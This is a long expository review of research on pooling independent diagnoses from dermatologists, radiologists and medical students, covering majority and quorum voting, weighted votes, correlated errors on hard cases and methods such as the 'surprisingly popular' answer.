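Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Collective human intelligence outperforms artificial intelligence in a skin lesion classification task*, asked 120 dermatologists to choose among six diagnoses for each of 30 cases, using remote voting devices. When answers were scored only as malignant or benign, the dermatologists were right 75.7% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 80.0% of the time. The majority vote also raised sensitivity from 77.8% to 82.4% and specificity from 73.0% to 76.9%.

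The majority got 24 of the 30 cases right (80.0%), and the average dermatologist got between 22 and 23, so the majority's advantage was little more than one case. The 95% confidence interval for the majority's accuracy runs from 62.7% to 90.5%, and the individual average is well inside it. The intervals for sensitivity (59.0% to 93.8%) and specificity (49.7% to 91.8%) are wider because each is based on fewer cases. The rates imply that 17 were malignant and 13 benign.

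The interval for the individual average is narrow, from 73.8% to 77.5%, because 120 dermatologists gave 3,600 answers. But all those answers concern the same 30 lesions, and another 30 could easily have produced a different result. Adding more dermatologists would not have reduced that uncertainty much. Winkler and colleagues report that the majority's advantage was statistically significant (P < 0.001), which is good evidence that the vote beat the average dermatologist on these lesions but much weaker evidence that it would do so on others.

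The same caution applies to the title's claim about artificial intelligence. The two neural networks in the study were commercial products of the time, and the one that classified lesions as malignant or benign got 21 of the 30 cases right, three fewer than the majority.

The votes also may not have been independent. A voting device removes some of the pressure to conform, because people don't have to announce their choice, but it doesn't stop neighbours from conferring. Winkler and colleagues describe the dermatologists as an "interconnected" group. If some of them did talk, the result is partly evidence about discussion. Either way, the majority got six cases wrong, so even a group of 120 dermatologists can make shared errors.

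### What the selection of images does to the gains

Pooling improved both sensitivity and specificity in all three studies. Sensitivity rose by eight percentage points for three experienced dermatologists, by about four for eight nonexperts and by nearly five for the 120 readers. Specificity rose by three or four points in every case. The finding that pooling helps is well supported, since it held across different readers, images and ways of voting. The gains may not be the same size in a clinic, because each study used a selected set of lesions.

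Malignant lesions were common in all of these studies. They made up 40% of each round in the online game and, by the rates above, 57% of Winkler and colleagues' cases. In the 2000 data set, a quarter of the lesions were melanomas, and all the harmless ones had looked suspicious enough to remove. Most spots that worry patients are much easier to dismiss, and when one dermatologist is already right, adding two more can't improve the result. If nine out of ten harmless spots in a clinic were obvious to every reader and the rest were like those in the 2000 data set, moving from one reader to three would prevent 3 false alarms per 1,000 harmless spots, rather than the 30 expected from the test figures.

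The 2000 set also excluded blurred photographs, large lesions and lesions for which the pathologists couldn't settle on a diagnosis, all of which readers might have found harder. This made the reference diagnoses more reliable, but a doctor might well want a second opinion on the excluded cases. Pooling could help more with them than with clear images if readers are unsure in different ways. It could also help less, because a blurred photograph hides the same detail from everyone.

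The online game used a less strict reference standard for its harmless lesions. Tissue examination confirmed every malignant diagnosis, but the reference diagnosis for a third of the ordinary moles was a consensus of experts. On those images, a reader who judges moles the way the experts do scores well even if the experts were wrong. This may make single experts look more accurate than they are in the comparison with nonexpert panels.

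## Measured gains for mammograms

Pooling also made mammogram readings more accurate. Wolf and colleagues analyzed 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist working alone recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of the women without it. With one quorum, simulated panels of five found 86.1% of the cancers and recalled about as many women without cancer as a single reader. With a stricter quorum, they found about as many cancers as a single reader but recalled only 22.6% of the women without cancer.

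### Two settings of one dial

| Who decides | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Missed, of 100 women with cancer | Recalled, of 100 women without cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One radiologist | 0.762 | 0.336 | 24 | 34 |
| Five, set to find more cancers | 0.861 | about 0.336 | 14 | 34 |
| Five, set to recall fewer healthy women | about 0.762 | 0.226 | 24 | 23 |

The same five radiologists could produce either result, depending only on how many must vote for recall. A screening programme has to choose between the two improvements or accept part of each. If the panel's ROC curve has the simple shape described earlier, a threshold in between would give a sensitivity of about 0.82 with a false-positive rate of about 0.28.

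Wolf and colleagues used half of the mammograms to find the threshold that kept each panel's false-positive rate at 0.336, or its sensitivity at 0.762. A real panel of five can only require a whole number of votes from one to five, so it may not be able to match these rates exactly. The published figures are averages over 2,500 panels with different thresholds.

Single readers had a d′ of about 1.1, and panels of five had a d′ of about 1.5 at both settings, as expected for two points on the same curve. Under the majority rule, five average radiologists with independent errors would have had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.21, for a d′ of 2.1. Pooling achieved about a third of the gain that independent errors would have allowed, which suggests that the radiologists misread many of the same mammograms.

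Even so, few other methods reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Wolf and colleagues note that the computer-aided detection software then common in the United States generally found more cancers but also caused more false alarms. Looking at an image for longer seems to involve a similar trade-off. Carney, Bogart and colleagues, in *Association Between Time Spent Interpreting, Level of Confidence and Accuracy of Screening Mammography* (2012), timed radiologists on the first of the tests that later supplied the readings for the panels. When a woman had cancer, each extra minute went with a 12% higher chance that the radiologist would recall her. When she didn't, and the radiologist felt very confident, each extra minute went with a 42% higher chance of an unnecessary recall. (Radiologists presumably look longer at images that already worry them, so the extra time may not have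 caused the extra recalls.)

### Majority, quorum and weighted votes

Wolf and colleagues compared three voting rules. Besides the majority rule and a quorum halfway between the readers' average sensitivity and false-positive rate, they tried a weighted quorum, which gives more accurate readers more say. A reader whose accuracy is p gets a vote with the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

A radiologist who is right 80% of the time therefore counts about 3.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. The researchers estimated each radiologist's accuracy on the tuning half of the mammograms.

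Under all three rules, larger panels found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, and on average they beat their best member. The weighted quorum had the highest overall accuracy, the plain quorum was slightly behind, and the majority rule was third. The weights may have added so little because the accuracy estimates were rough. A radiologist's accuracy measured on at most 91 mammograms can easily be off by five percentage points.

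The majority rule nevertheless found the most cancers. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the quorum's halfway threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more cancers. At the average rates the threshold is 0.549, slightly stricter than a majority. This makes no difference to a panel of five or nine with exactly average members, but most panels aren't exactly average, and each panel's threshold came from its own members' rates. A panel of five needed four votes if its threshold was above 0.6, and only two if it was 0.4 or lower. Since 0.549 is much closer to 0.6, panels probably ended up stricter than a majority more often than laxer. In panels of 11 or more, even a panel of average members needed an extra vote (seven of 11, eight of 13 or nine of 15).

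The ranking by overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In the 155-case version of the data that later papers use, 128 women had no cancer and 27 did, so specificity counts for nearly five times as much as sensitivity in the overall score. This favours a slightly strict rule. A screening programme that gives more weight to missed cancers might reasonably prefer the majority rule, or a quorum below one half.

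### How many readers are enough

The gains levelled off at around nine readers, and panels of up to 15 did only marginally better. A press release from IGB, the freshwater ecology institute in Berlin where Wolf worked, puts the plateau at about eight or ten readers and says pooling starts to help with three or four.

The gains from adding readers would level off even if the radiologists' errors were independent, but later. Majority panels of independent readers with these average rates would have a false-positive rate of 0.21 with five members, 0.15 with nine and 0.09 with fifteen. The real panels improved very little between nine and fifteen members, probably because most of the remaining errors were on mammograms that most of the radiologists misread. Adding readers from the same pool can't correct those errors by majority vote.

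A separate study of mammogram reading by Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues (2014) found that sensitivity improved significantly with up to 12 readers. Extra readers helped more with dense breast tissue, which can make tumours hard to see. The best panel size is therefore not fixed at nine, and probably varies with the images and the cost of another reading.

Because specialists' time is expensive, Wolf and colleagues suggest that two radiologists could read every mammogram and pass only the disputed ones to a larger panel. In the English records described earlier, the two readers disagreed about 6.4% of the women. If three more people read each of those mammograms, the programme would need about 2.2 readings per woman instead of five. However, the panel would never see a cancer that both first readers had missed, and the published gains come from panels that voted on every case.

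Pooling also makes sensitivity more consistent, a benefit that the averages don't show. In their 2021 paper, Kurvers and colleagues drew pairs of radiologists at random from the same data and found that their sensitivities differed by 13 percentage points on average. Two panels of five, each voting by majority, differed by only 6 points. A woman's chance of having her cancer found would therefore depend less on who read her mammogram. The average value of c stayed the same as panels grew, so the panels were no more or less inclined to recall women than single readers.

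### Where the mammograms came from

The mammograms came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American registries that link screening results to later cancer diagnoses. Carney and colleagues drew them from examinations between 2000 and 2003 of women aged 40 to 69, and included an earlier mammogram of each woman for comparison. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months of the examination, and as free of cancer if none appeared for at least two years.

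The researchers selected cases at random only within groups, and they deliberately included cancers that the original radiologist had missed and healthy women whom the original radiologist had recalled. Three experts, who didn't know the outcomes, graded how visible the findings were. They called a cancer "obvious" if they thought every ordinary radiologist should find it and "subtle" if they expected fewer than a quarter to do so.

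The radiologists read the images in two stages. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four sets of 109 cases. Two sets contained 15 cancers (14%) and two contained 30 (28%). In their ordinary work, these radiologists typically found about four cancers per 1,000 screening examinations. The researchers told them that cancer would be more common than in screening, but not how common.

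The second stage followed a teaching experiment. In *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned radiologists to a one-day seminar, a DVD with similar lessons or no teaching, and later gave everyone the same new set of 110 cases, 15 of them cancers. Some answers in the pooled data therefore come from readers who had just had extra training. Kurvers and colleagues (2019) combined the two stages anyway because the three groups didn't differ strongly. The training can't explain why panels beat single readers, since both scores come from the same answers.

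This two-stage design is also why later papers use 155 mammograms instead of 182. Radiologists had seen different cases in the first stage, so some mammograms lacked readings from many of them. Kurvers and colleagues kept only the cases that all 101 radiologists had read, and where someone had read a case in both stages, they dropped the second reading. That left 15,655 readings. By subtraction, the other 27 mammograms had only about 43 readings each, so a panel of five drawn at random would typically have had two answers for each of them instead of five.

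The 155 cases include 27 cancers, so each cancer accounts for almost four percentage points of sensitivity. A rise from 0.762 to 0.861 on this set would mean finding between two and three more cancers. As with the 30 skin lesions, a different set of cases could have given a noticeably different result.

### A harder test than everyday screening

The radiologists did far worse on the test than in their own clinics. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Conducting a Randomized Clinical Trial* (Carney, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) draws on clinical records for 82 of the 102 radiologists who finished the trial. Over the previous five years, their median sensitivity was 86.8% and their median specificity was 90.7%, which gives a d′ of roughly 2.4, compared with 1.1 on the test.

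Knowing that the test contained many cancers may have made the radiologists quicker to recall women. But a lower threshold alone would have raised their sensitivity as well as their false-positive rate, and their sensitivity was about ten percentage points lower than in the clinic, so the images with cancer must have been harder to tell from those without. One likely reason is the deliberate choice of cases that had misled other radiologists. Another may be that the radiologists viewed scanned copies of old films on a home computer, an office computer or a borrowed laptop. According to Geller and colleagues, more than 80% of them read digital mammograms in their normal work.

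The size of the gain therefore can't carry over directly to screening. Panels of five cut the false-positive rate on the test by 11 percentage points, but these radiologists' entire false-positive rate in practice was only about 9%. Sensitivity has more room to improve, but the test can't show how much pooling would raise it on ordinary mammograms.

The readers were also volunteers. Kurvers and colleagues report that 101 of the 409 radiologists invited completed everything, while Carney and colleagues report 102 of 403. Those who finished generally had fewer years of experience reading mammograms than those who declined, and more of them were women, but the two groups had nearly the same clinical results. Median sensitivity was 86.8% in both groups, and specificity was 90.7% for those who finished and 91.3% for those who declined. The use of volunteers is therefore a smaller concern than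 the choice of mammograms.

The radiologists' decisions in the test also didn't affect any patients, unlike decisions in a clinic. There, a missed cancer can harm a woman and lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary recall makes her anxious and gives the staff more work. A test removes both pressures, and it isn't obvious whether that makes radiologists more or less willing to recall.

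## Why the gain depends on how hard the cases are

Pooling helped with both skin lesions and mammograms, but less than it would have if the readers' errors were independent. In the 2015 skin-lesion study, panels of three had a false-positive rate of 0.14 instead of the predicted 0.08. In Wolf and colleagues' mammogram study, panels of five achieved only about a third of the predicted gain. (Both predictions are calculations from the studies' average rates, not findings of the studies.)

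The gap arises because the readers all looked at the same images, and some images are harder than others. Their errors were therefore related, even though each reader worked alone. Unequal skill doesn't explain the gap. Randomly drawn panels have a fair mix of good and bad readers, so if their errors were independent, the average panel would score almost exactly as predicted.

### How readers who never meet make the same mistakes

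Suppose a tumour lies in dense tissue, and each radiologist who reads the mammogram has a 30% chance of finding it, whatever the others decide. Their errors on this mammogram are independent. But across a whole set of mammograms, their errors are correlated, because a cancer that one radiologist misses is probably one of the harder ones, so the next radiologist is more likely than usual to miss it too.

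Let p be the share of readers who are right about a particular case, and M(p) the chance that a majority of the panel is right about it. The panel's accuracy is the average of M(p) over all cases. Condorcet's formula instead applies M to the readers' average accuracy, which treats every case as equally hard.

For a panel of three, the gain on a single case is

M(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is the same expression as in Condorcet's theorem, but p now describes the case rather than the reader. The gain is largest, at 9.6 percentage points, when 79% of readers are right. It falls to 4.3 points when 95% are right, because few errors are left to correct, and to zero at 50%. Below 50%, voting lowers accuracy, by as much as 9.6 points when only 21% of readers are right. A panel of three comes close to the maximum gain only if nearly every case is moderately hard.

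The 27 melanomas in the 2015 study seem to have been cases like that. Sensitivity rose by eight points, which is close to the maximum, and a majority of all 40 dermatologists recognised every melanoma. The 81 harmless lesions must have been more mixed. If three quarters of them were each judged correctly by 95% of dermatologists, and the rest by only 47%, single readers would have a false-positive rate of 0.17 and panels of three a rate of 0.14, as in the study. Other mixes would also fit, but this one shows that a modest number of confusing lesions is enough to explain the gap.

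### Two sets of cancers with the same average

The same reasoning applies to a panel of five radiologists. Suppose a single radiologist finds 76% of the cancers in each of two sets, the rate in Wolf and colleagues' study.

- In the polarised set, 70% of the cancers are clear, and 95% of radiologists find each of them. The other 30% are misleading, and only 32% of radiologists find each of those.
- In the graded set, half of the cancers are clear (95% of radiologists find each one), 30% are moderately hard (65%) and 20% are hard (45%).

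The table gives the sensitivity of different panels on each set, with a set of equally hard cancers for comparison.

| Set of cancers | One radiologist | Three votes of five | Two votes of five | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All equally hard | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Graded | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Polarised | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

On the polarised set, a majority vote of five radiologists does no better overall than a single radiologist. It finds nearly all the clear cancers but only 19% of the misleading ones, where a single radiologist would find 32%. Adding readers lowers that 19% further, and a very large panel finds every clear cancer but no misleading ones, so it does worse overall than one radiologist.

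On the graded set, a majority vote of five readers gains five points. Larger panels do better, reaching about 0.84 with a few dozen readers. After that, adding readers loses more on the hard cancers than it gains on the moderately hard ones. Real panels may level off at around nine or ten readers for a similar reason.

The correlation between two readers' errors measures how uneven the cases are. If the readers are interchangeable, it is

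correlation = variance of p across cases / [average p × (1 − average p)]

The correlation is 0 for the equally hard cancers, 0.22 for the graded set and 0.46 for the polarised set. The correlation alone doesn't determine the gain, which also depends on whether slightly more or slightly fewer than half of readers get the hard cases right.

### Fewer votes for cancers that most readers miss

A majority vote can't reliably find a cancer that 32% of radiologists see, but a rule that requires fewer votes may. If two of five votes are enough for a recall, the panel finds 51% of these misleading cancers, compared with 19% when three are needed.

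A quorum of two also produces more false alarms than the majority rule. Suppose each radiologist had a 33.6% chance of voting to recall any woman without cancer, the average in Wolf and colleagues' study. The panel would then recall 54% of these women with a quorum of two, compared with 21% under the majority rule. Some healthy women's mammograms are much clearer than others, so the real increase would probably be smaller, but still large on a test like this one. At the 9% false-positive rate of ordinary screening, the same calculation gives a recall rate of about 7% with two votes and under 1% with three. Differences in difficulty between mammograms could raise the two-vote rate above 9%.

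A smaller quorum will also miss most cancers that very few radiologists would notice. If only 5% would notice a cancer, a panel of five that requires two votes will catch it about 2% of the time.

### Kind and wicked cases

In their 2019 paper, Kurvers and colleagues call a case "kind" if most readers get it right and "wicked" if most get it wrong. They found moderate correlations between readers' decisions in both the mammogram and the skin-lesion data. Readers who usually agreed with their colleagues tended to be more accurate on kind cases, but not on wicked ones.

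Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, use a model to explain how most trained readers can be wrong about the same image. In the model, each reader notices several cues in an image and chooses the answer that most of those cues favour. In a wicked case, most of the available cues favour the wrong answer. A cancer with a smooth, round outline might be an example. Noticing more cues then makes a reader more likely to be wrong, just as adding readers makes a majority more likely to be wrong.

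They tested the model on 102 radiologists who had each read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The radiologists changed their answers about one time in five. How often this happened depended much more on the mammogram than on the radiologist. The more the radiologists had disagreed about a mammogram the first time, the more likely any one of them was to change their answer the second time. A "considerable subset" of the mammograms were wicked.

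The appearance of the breast explains some of these shared errors. In *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues (2023) had 20 radiologists from an Asian country and 16 from a Pacific one read the same 60 mammograms of dense breasts. The researchers scored each mammogram's difficulty by the share of radiologists who got it wrong. They then tested whether a computer model could tell the hardest third from the easiest third using only measurements of brightness and texture.

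For mammograms without cancer, the model's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.90 for one group and 0.75 for the other. For missed cancers it averaged 0.66 and 0.73, which is better than chance but based on only 15 or 16 cancers per group. Leaving out the middle third also made the task easier. Still, if a program can predict from texture alone which cancer-free mammograms many radiologists will flag as suspicious, those false alarms are not independent of each other.

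### Images that mislead dermatologists and neural networks alike

Readers with the same training might share errors because of what they learned rather than because of the images. One way to check is to compare them with neural networks, which learn differently. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin lesions in images from a public collection, and tested each on images it had not trained on. All five misdiagnosed the same 823 images. If each network's errors had been spread at random, the researchers would have expected zero to three such images.

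The networks had learned from the same photographs, so they could have learned the same errors. The researchers therefore showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of the difficult images and 80 that all five networks had got right. The dermatologists judged the images separately and didn't know the diagnoses. The table covers the images on which they reached a majority diagnosis, except for the last row, which gives kappa for agreement among the dermatologists.

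| Result | Networks all right | Networks all wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority named the right disease | 49 of 74 (66%) | 45 of 152 (30%) |
| Melanomas the majority recognised | 9 of 10 | 31 of 58 |
| Specificity for melanoma | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Kappa among the dermatologists | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Agreement between the majority vote of six very experienced dermatologists and the reference diagnosis, also measured by kappa, was 0.61 on the control images. On the difficult images, which the networks had misclassified, it was 0.08, hardly better than chance.

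Some of these errors matter more than others. The majority didn't recognise any of the 14 basal cell carcinomas among the difficult images, but it called 11 of them squamous cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis (a precancerous growth), so a doctor would probably have acted on them anyway. The 27 missed melanomas are more worrying, because the majority called 18 of them ordinary moles. It also called 13 of 26 ordinary moles melanoma.

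Cino and colleagues name image quality as a main cause. The dermatologists complained that 18 of the 270 images were blurred or otherwise poor, but the researchers left those images out of the analysis of difficult cases, so poor images can't explain the results in the table. Wrong reference diagnoses are also an unlikely explanation, because 245 of the 254 difficult images with a traceable source of diagnosis had tissue confirmation. Some lesions may not show their identifying features in a photograph.

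Every network had classified the control images correctly, so the contrast exaggerates the difference between hard cases and ordinary ones. Cino and colleagues also don't report how well the dermatologists did individually, so we can't tell whether voting helped or hurt on the difficult images. Their results do show that image sets can contain many cases that experts' votes get wrong, and that many of the same images are hard for both people and networks.

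### Novices with different errors

Pooling can also improve accuracy a great deal when the readers are weak. Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024), in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, analysed answers from a phone app on which 315 people, most of them medical students, sorted skin lesions into seven categories, with 20 seconds per image. The app told them the right answer on training images but not on the 1,511 test images. A single vote per test image was right 56.9% of the time. Pooling eight votes raised accuracy to 74.9%, about the same as a single dermatologist in an earlier study (74.7%), and pooling all 21 to 25 votes raised it to 78.2%.

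Having seven categories helps the panel because the right answer can win without a majority. If 40% of the voters choose the right disease and the other 60% are spread over six wrong ones, the right answer will usually win, whereas it would lose a yes-or-no vote with 40%. But the wrong votes don't spread evenly, and when most people make the same mistake, the panel makes it too. On the training images, for example, people mistook ordinary moles for melanoma 13.8% of the time and for actinic keratosis only 3.9% of the time.

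Hasan and colleagues tried to correct for this by using what the training images revealed about the task and the voters:

| How the votes count | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Equally | 78.2% |
| By each person's accuracy | 79.6% |
| By the mistakes the whole group tends to make | 77.7% |
| By the mistakes each person tends to make | 79.0% |
| By each person's accuracy and how common each disease is | 79.8% |

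Knowing which diseases people in general confuse didn't help. Allowing for how common each disease is added 0.2 points but slightly reduced average accuracy across the seven diseases, because it favours the common ones. Choosing the best voters for each image worked about as well as weighting, and the top seven reached 80.3%. The best combination of the two methods reached about 80.5%. The first eight votes had added 18 points, so the number of voters mattered far more than these refinements.

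Weighting votes by people's typical mistakes assumes that voters err independently once the true disease is known. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because people notice similar cues. Measuring how correlated the errors are would require many people to judge the same images, but on the app everyone saw a different selection.

Nonexperts in the online game described earlier sorted similar images into the same seven categories as the app's users and started at nearly the same accuracy (58.6%), but pooling eight votes raised it only to 68.5%. The app's users may have gained more because their mistakes were less alike. But the game also used a different mix of diseases, and its simulated panels sometimes counted one person twice, so the reason is uncertain. Either way, the accuracy of single readers is a poor guide to how much a panel will gain.

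### Gains measured case by case

The most direct test would be to sort images by difficulty and measure the gain from pooling in each group. No one seems to have done this for skin lesions or mammograms, although the data to do it exist. The closest substitute is the split between quick and slow answers in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, since people tend to hesitate over hard images.

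When players answered slowly, pooling eight answers raised sensitivity for malignant lesions from 66.3% to 70.9% and specificity from 69.7% to 76.5%. Pooling quick answers brought no such improvement. Pooling therefore helped more where single readers were less sure, as we would expect if most slow answers were for moderately hard images. But players may take different amounts of time on the same image, so answer time is a rough measure of difficulty.

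In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) simulated panels of three to nine family doctors who had diagnosed fictitious patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or shortness of breath. Each panel's answer was its most common diagnosis. Single doctors correctly diagnosed the nine patients described in writing 63% of the time, and pooling improved accuracy for eight of these patients and reduced it for one. The 12 patients played by actors were harder to diagnose. Single doctors were right 48% of the time, and pooling reduced accuracy for five of the patients.

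Pooling tended to do worse on harder cases. When the doctors received a list of possible diagnoses at the start, their individual accuracy with the actors rose to 57%, and the number of patients for whom pooling did harm fell from five to two. Blanchard and colleagues also found that, when the right diagnosis was the most common one, pooling helped more if the wrong answers differed from each other. With so few patients, the proportions could easily differ elsewhere, but the pattern fits the theory well. It also suggests giving readers better information can turn some wicked cases into kind ones.

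### Asking readers to predict the vote

Even if most readers are wrong about a case, a few may know the right answer, and they may also know that they are in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this to pick out the right answer in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask people for their own answer and how they think others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

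One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but expected to be outnumbered. The average predicted share for "yes" was therefore very high. The actual share was lower, so the method's answer was "no".

The method could work the same way for a skin lesion. Suppose 40% of dermatologists recognise an unusual type of melanoma, while 10% would say "melanoma" for a mole that resembles it, so the majority says "mole" in both cases. Dermatologists who know these rates but aren't sure which lesion they are looking at should predict a melanoma vote between 10% and 40%. If the lesion is a melanoma, the actual 40% exceeds the average prediction and the panel reaches the right diagnosis. In effect, the readers' predictions set a separate quorum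 for each case, between its false-positive rate and its sensitivity, and nobody has to estimate those rates from old cases.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions, including 80 skin lesions that 25 dermatologists judged as benign or malignant. The dermatologists had an average of 10.5 years' experience, and each saw 60 of the lesions. Over all 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. For the lesions, as in each of the other studies, the method agreed with the truth more closely, as measured by kappa, than majority voting and two methods based on confidence.

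That is promising but limited evidence for medicine. Eighty lesions are too few to measure a modest advantage well. In the researchers' simulations, a study with 50 questions and 30 people would find a statistically significant advantage only 40% of the time. The lesions had also passed an expert dermatologist's quality check, so the method has not been tested on blurred images like those that readers complained about in 2026.

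The method also needs some readers to recognise what the majority misses, so it cannot catch a melanoma that looks like a mole to everybody. It takes readers more work too, because they must predict how the votes will split on every case. If they find this too hard and guess an even split, the result moves back towards the ordinary majority vote, so the main risk is wasted effort.

### Sending split votes for further review

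A simpler remedy is to treat disagreement as a warning that the panel may be wrong. If the readers are nearly evenly divided, the case goes to a specialist or the patient has another test. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, examined the votes of the 40 dermatologists on the 108 lesions. Larger majorities were right more often, and nearly unanimous ones were almost always right.

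The reliability of a near-unanimous vote depends on the kind of question. Lee and Lee found very different patterns in eight other data sets. When fantasy football experts agreed almost completely about which of two players would score more, they were right only about 60% of the time. The dermatologists' near-unanimous votes may have been so reliable partly because the organisers chose sharp photographs and lesions with a clear tissue diagnosis.

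A split vote is a sign of doubt, but a unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Litvinova and colleagues found that confidence has the same problem, since radiologists were more confident when they agreed with each other, whether or not the majority was right. In the study's model, choosing the more confident of a reader's two conflicting answers improves accuracy on kind cases and reduces it on wicked ones.

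How many errors go unflagged depends on how misleading the cases are. If 32% of radiologists see a cancer, then when most of a five-person panel misses it, at least one member will still vote for recall 82% of the time. If only 5% see it, all five will usually agree that nothing is wrong.

Two readers give much less protection in the polarised set. Both would miss the same 14% of the cancers, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

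For flagged cases, new evidence such as a tissue sample, an ultrasound scan or an examination in person is more useful than more readers with the same training and the same image. Those readers would probably repeat the split, and if fewer than half of them tend to be right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Extra votes can still help with moderately hard cases where votes are cheap, as on the phone app, where each answer cost about 1.2 cents. Hasan and colleagues suggest stopping early when the first few voters agree and collecting more votes when they don't. This saves money but misses errors that the first few voters all make.

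Catching those errors requires a warning that doesn't come from the votes, and a check of image quality might provide one. Cino and colleagues combined several measures of blur into a single score. At one setting, it rejected 83% of the images that dermatologists had called poor and 37% of the good ones. A more lenient setting rejected 61% of the poor images and 26% of the good ones. Some false warnings might be acceptable, because a clinic could retake a blurred photograph while the patient is still there. But the check would not flag a sharp photograph of a melanoma that looks exactly like a mole.

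## Choosing who sits on the panel

A panel's accuracy depends on its members as well as its cases. A panel beats its best member when the members are about equally accurate, but the best member does better alone when their accuracy differs widely, according to *Diagnoses*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about a 2016 paper led by Ralf Kurvers. The paper used more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, the same radiologists and dermatologists as in the simulated panels described earlier.

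The researchers tried the majority rule and a rule that adopts the most confident reader's answer. The confidence rule can also settle a disagreement between two people. The pattern held for panels of different sizes, and whether the best member was more or less accurate.

### Two panels of three

Panel members need to be similarly accurate, as the arithmetic for a panel of three shows. Such a panel overrules its best member only when both of the others disagree with that member. The table shows how often this happens in 1,000 cases if the readers' errors are independent.

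| Accuracy of the three readers | Best reader wrongly overruled | Best reader rightly overruled | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 | 144 | 36 | 0.79 |
| 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 | 50 | 113 | 0.86 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 63 | 147 | 0.78 |

In the panel with one excellent reader, the two weaker readers outvote a correct answer four times as often as they outvote a wrong one. The majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the excellent reader alone. In the panel with accuracies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75, the best reader is less accurate, but the majority is right 6 percentage points more often than that reader.

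A majority of three beats its best member only if the other two members' odds of being right, multiplied together, are higher than the best member's. A reader who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time have odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the colleagues' odds gives 2.25, far below 9. To improve on that reader, the two colleagues would each have to be right more than 75% of the time.

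Adding more weak readers helps very slowly. With eight colleagues at 0.60 accuracy instead of two, the majority is right 80% of the time, and it would take more than 30 such colleagues for the majority to match the excellent reader working alone.

However, unequal skill doesn't make the panel itself less accurate. Readers with accuracies of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60 have the same average as three readers at 0.70, and their majority vote is slightly more accurate (0.792 against 0.784). Unequal skill does make the panel's best member harder to outperform.

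The weighted votes described earlier deal with this automatically. If each reader's weight is the log of their odds of being correct, the reader at 0.90 outweighs the two colleagues at 0.60 combined, so the panel follows that reader. In the panel of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75, any two members outweigh the third, so the majority decides. But setting the weights requires a good estimate of each reader's accuracy.

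### Why panels of radiologists beat their best member on average

Wolf and colleagues found in 2015 that panels of radiologists outperformed their best member. This held even for larger panels, whose best members were better because a larger group is more likely to include someone very good.

The 2016 result doesn't contradict this, although both papers used the same radiologists. Wolf and colleagues averaged over randomly drawn panels, and panels can do better on average even if many of them do worse than their best member. The 2016 paper instead compared panels of similar members with panels of dissimilar ones.

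Most random panels probably had members similar enough in accuracy for pooling to help. The average radiologist was right on about 68% of the 155 mammograms that everyone read. If errors were independent, a majority vote between two such radiologists and a third would be more accurate than the third alone, as long as the third's accuracy was below about 82%. Shared errors lower that threshold because they make two readers who agree less likely to be right. Even so, a radiologist would have to be well above average for pooling with two average colleagues to reduce accuracy.

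### How large a difference is too large

Kurvers and colleagues' 2018 study of spine images quantified the limit. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists read 300 X-rays, and 14 read magnetic resonance (MR) images, in three groups with 100 images each. They looked for serious problems such as fractures, infections and tumours.

On the X-rays, pooling gave all 250 simulated panels of each size, from three to nine members, a higher Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) than their members had on average. Going from one reader to three brought the largest improvement. Specificity rose in every panel, but sensitivity did not rise in some panels of three or five.

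The researchers formed every possible panel of three readers and compared each with its best member. For each panel, they used 70% of the images to identify the best reader and measure how much the three differed, then scored the panel and that reader on the other 30%. They repeated this with 500 random splits per panel.

Panels did better than their best member when the average difference in Youden's index between pairs of members was below 0.17, and worse when it was above. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the average difference is 0.07 for the panel with accuracies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75, and 0.40 for the panel with accuracies of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60. The first panel is below the measured limit and the second is above it, which is consistent with the arithmetic for both.

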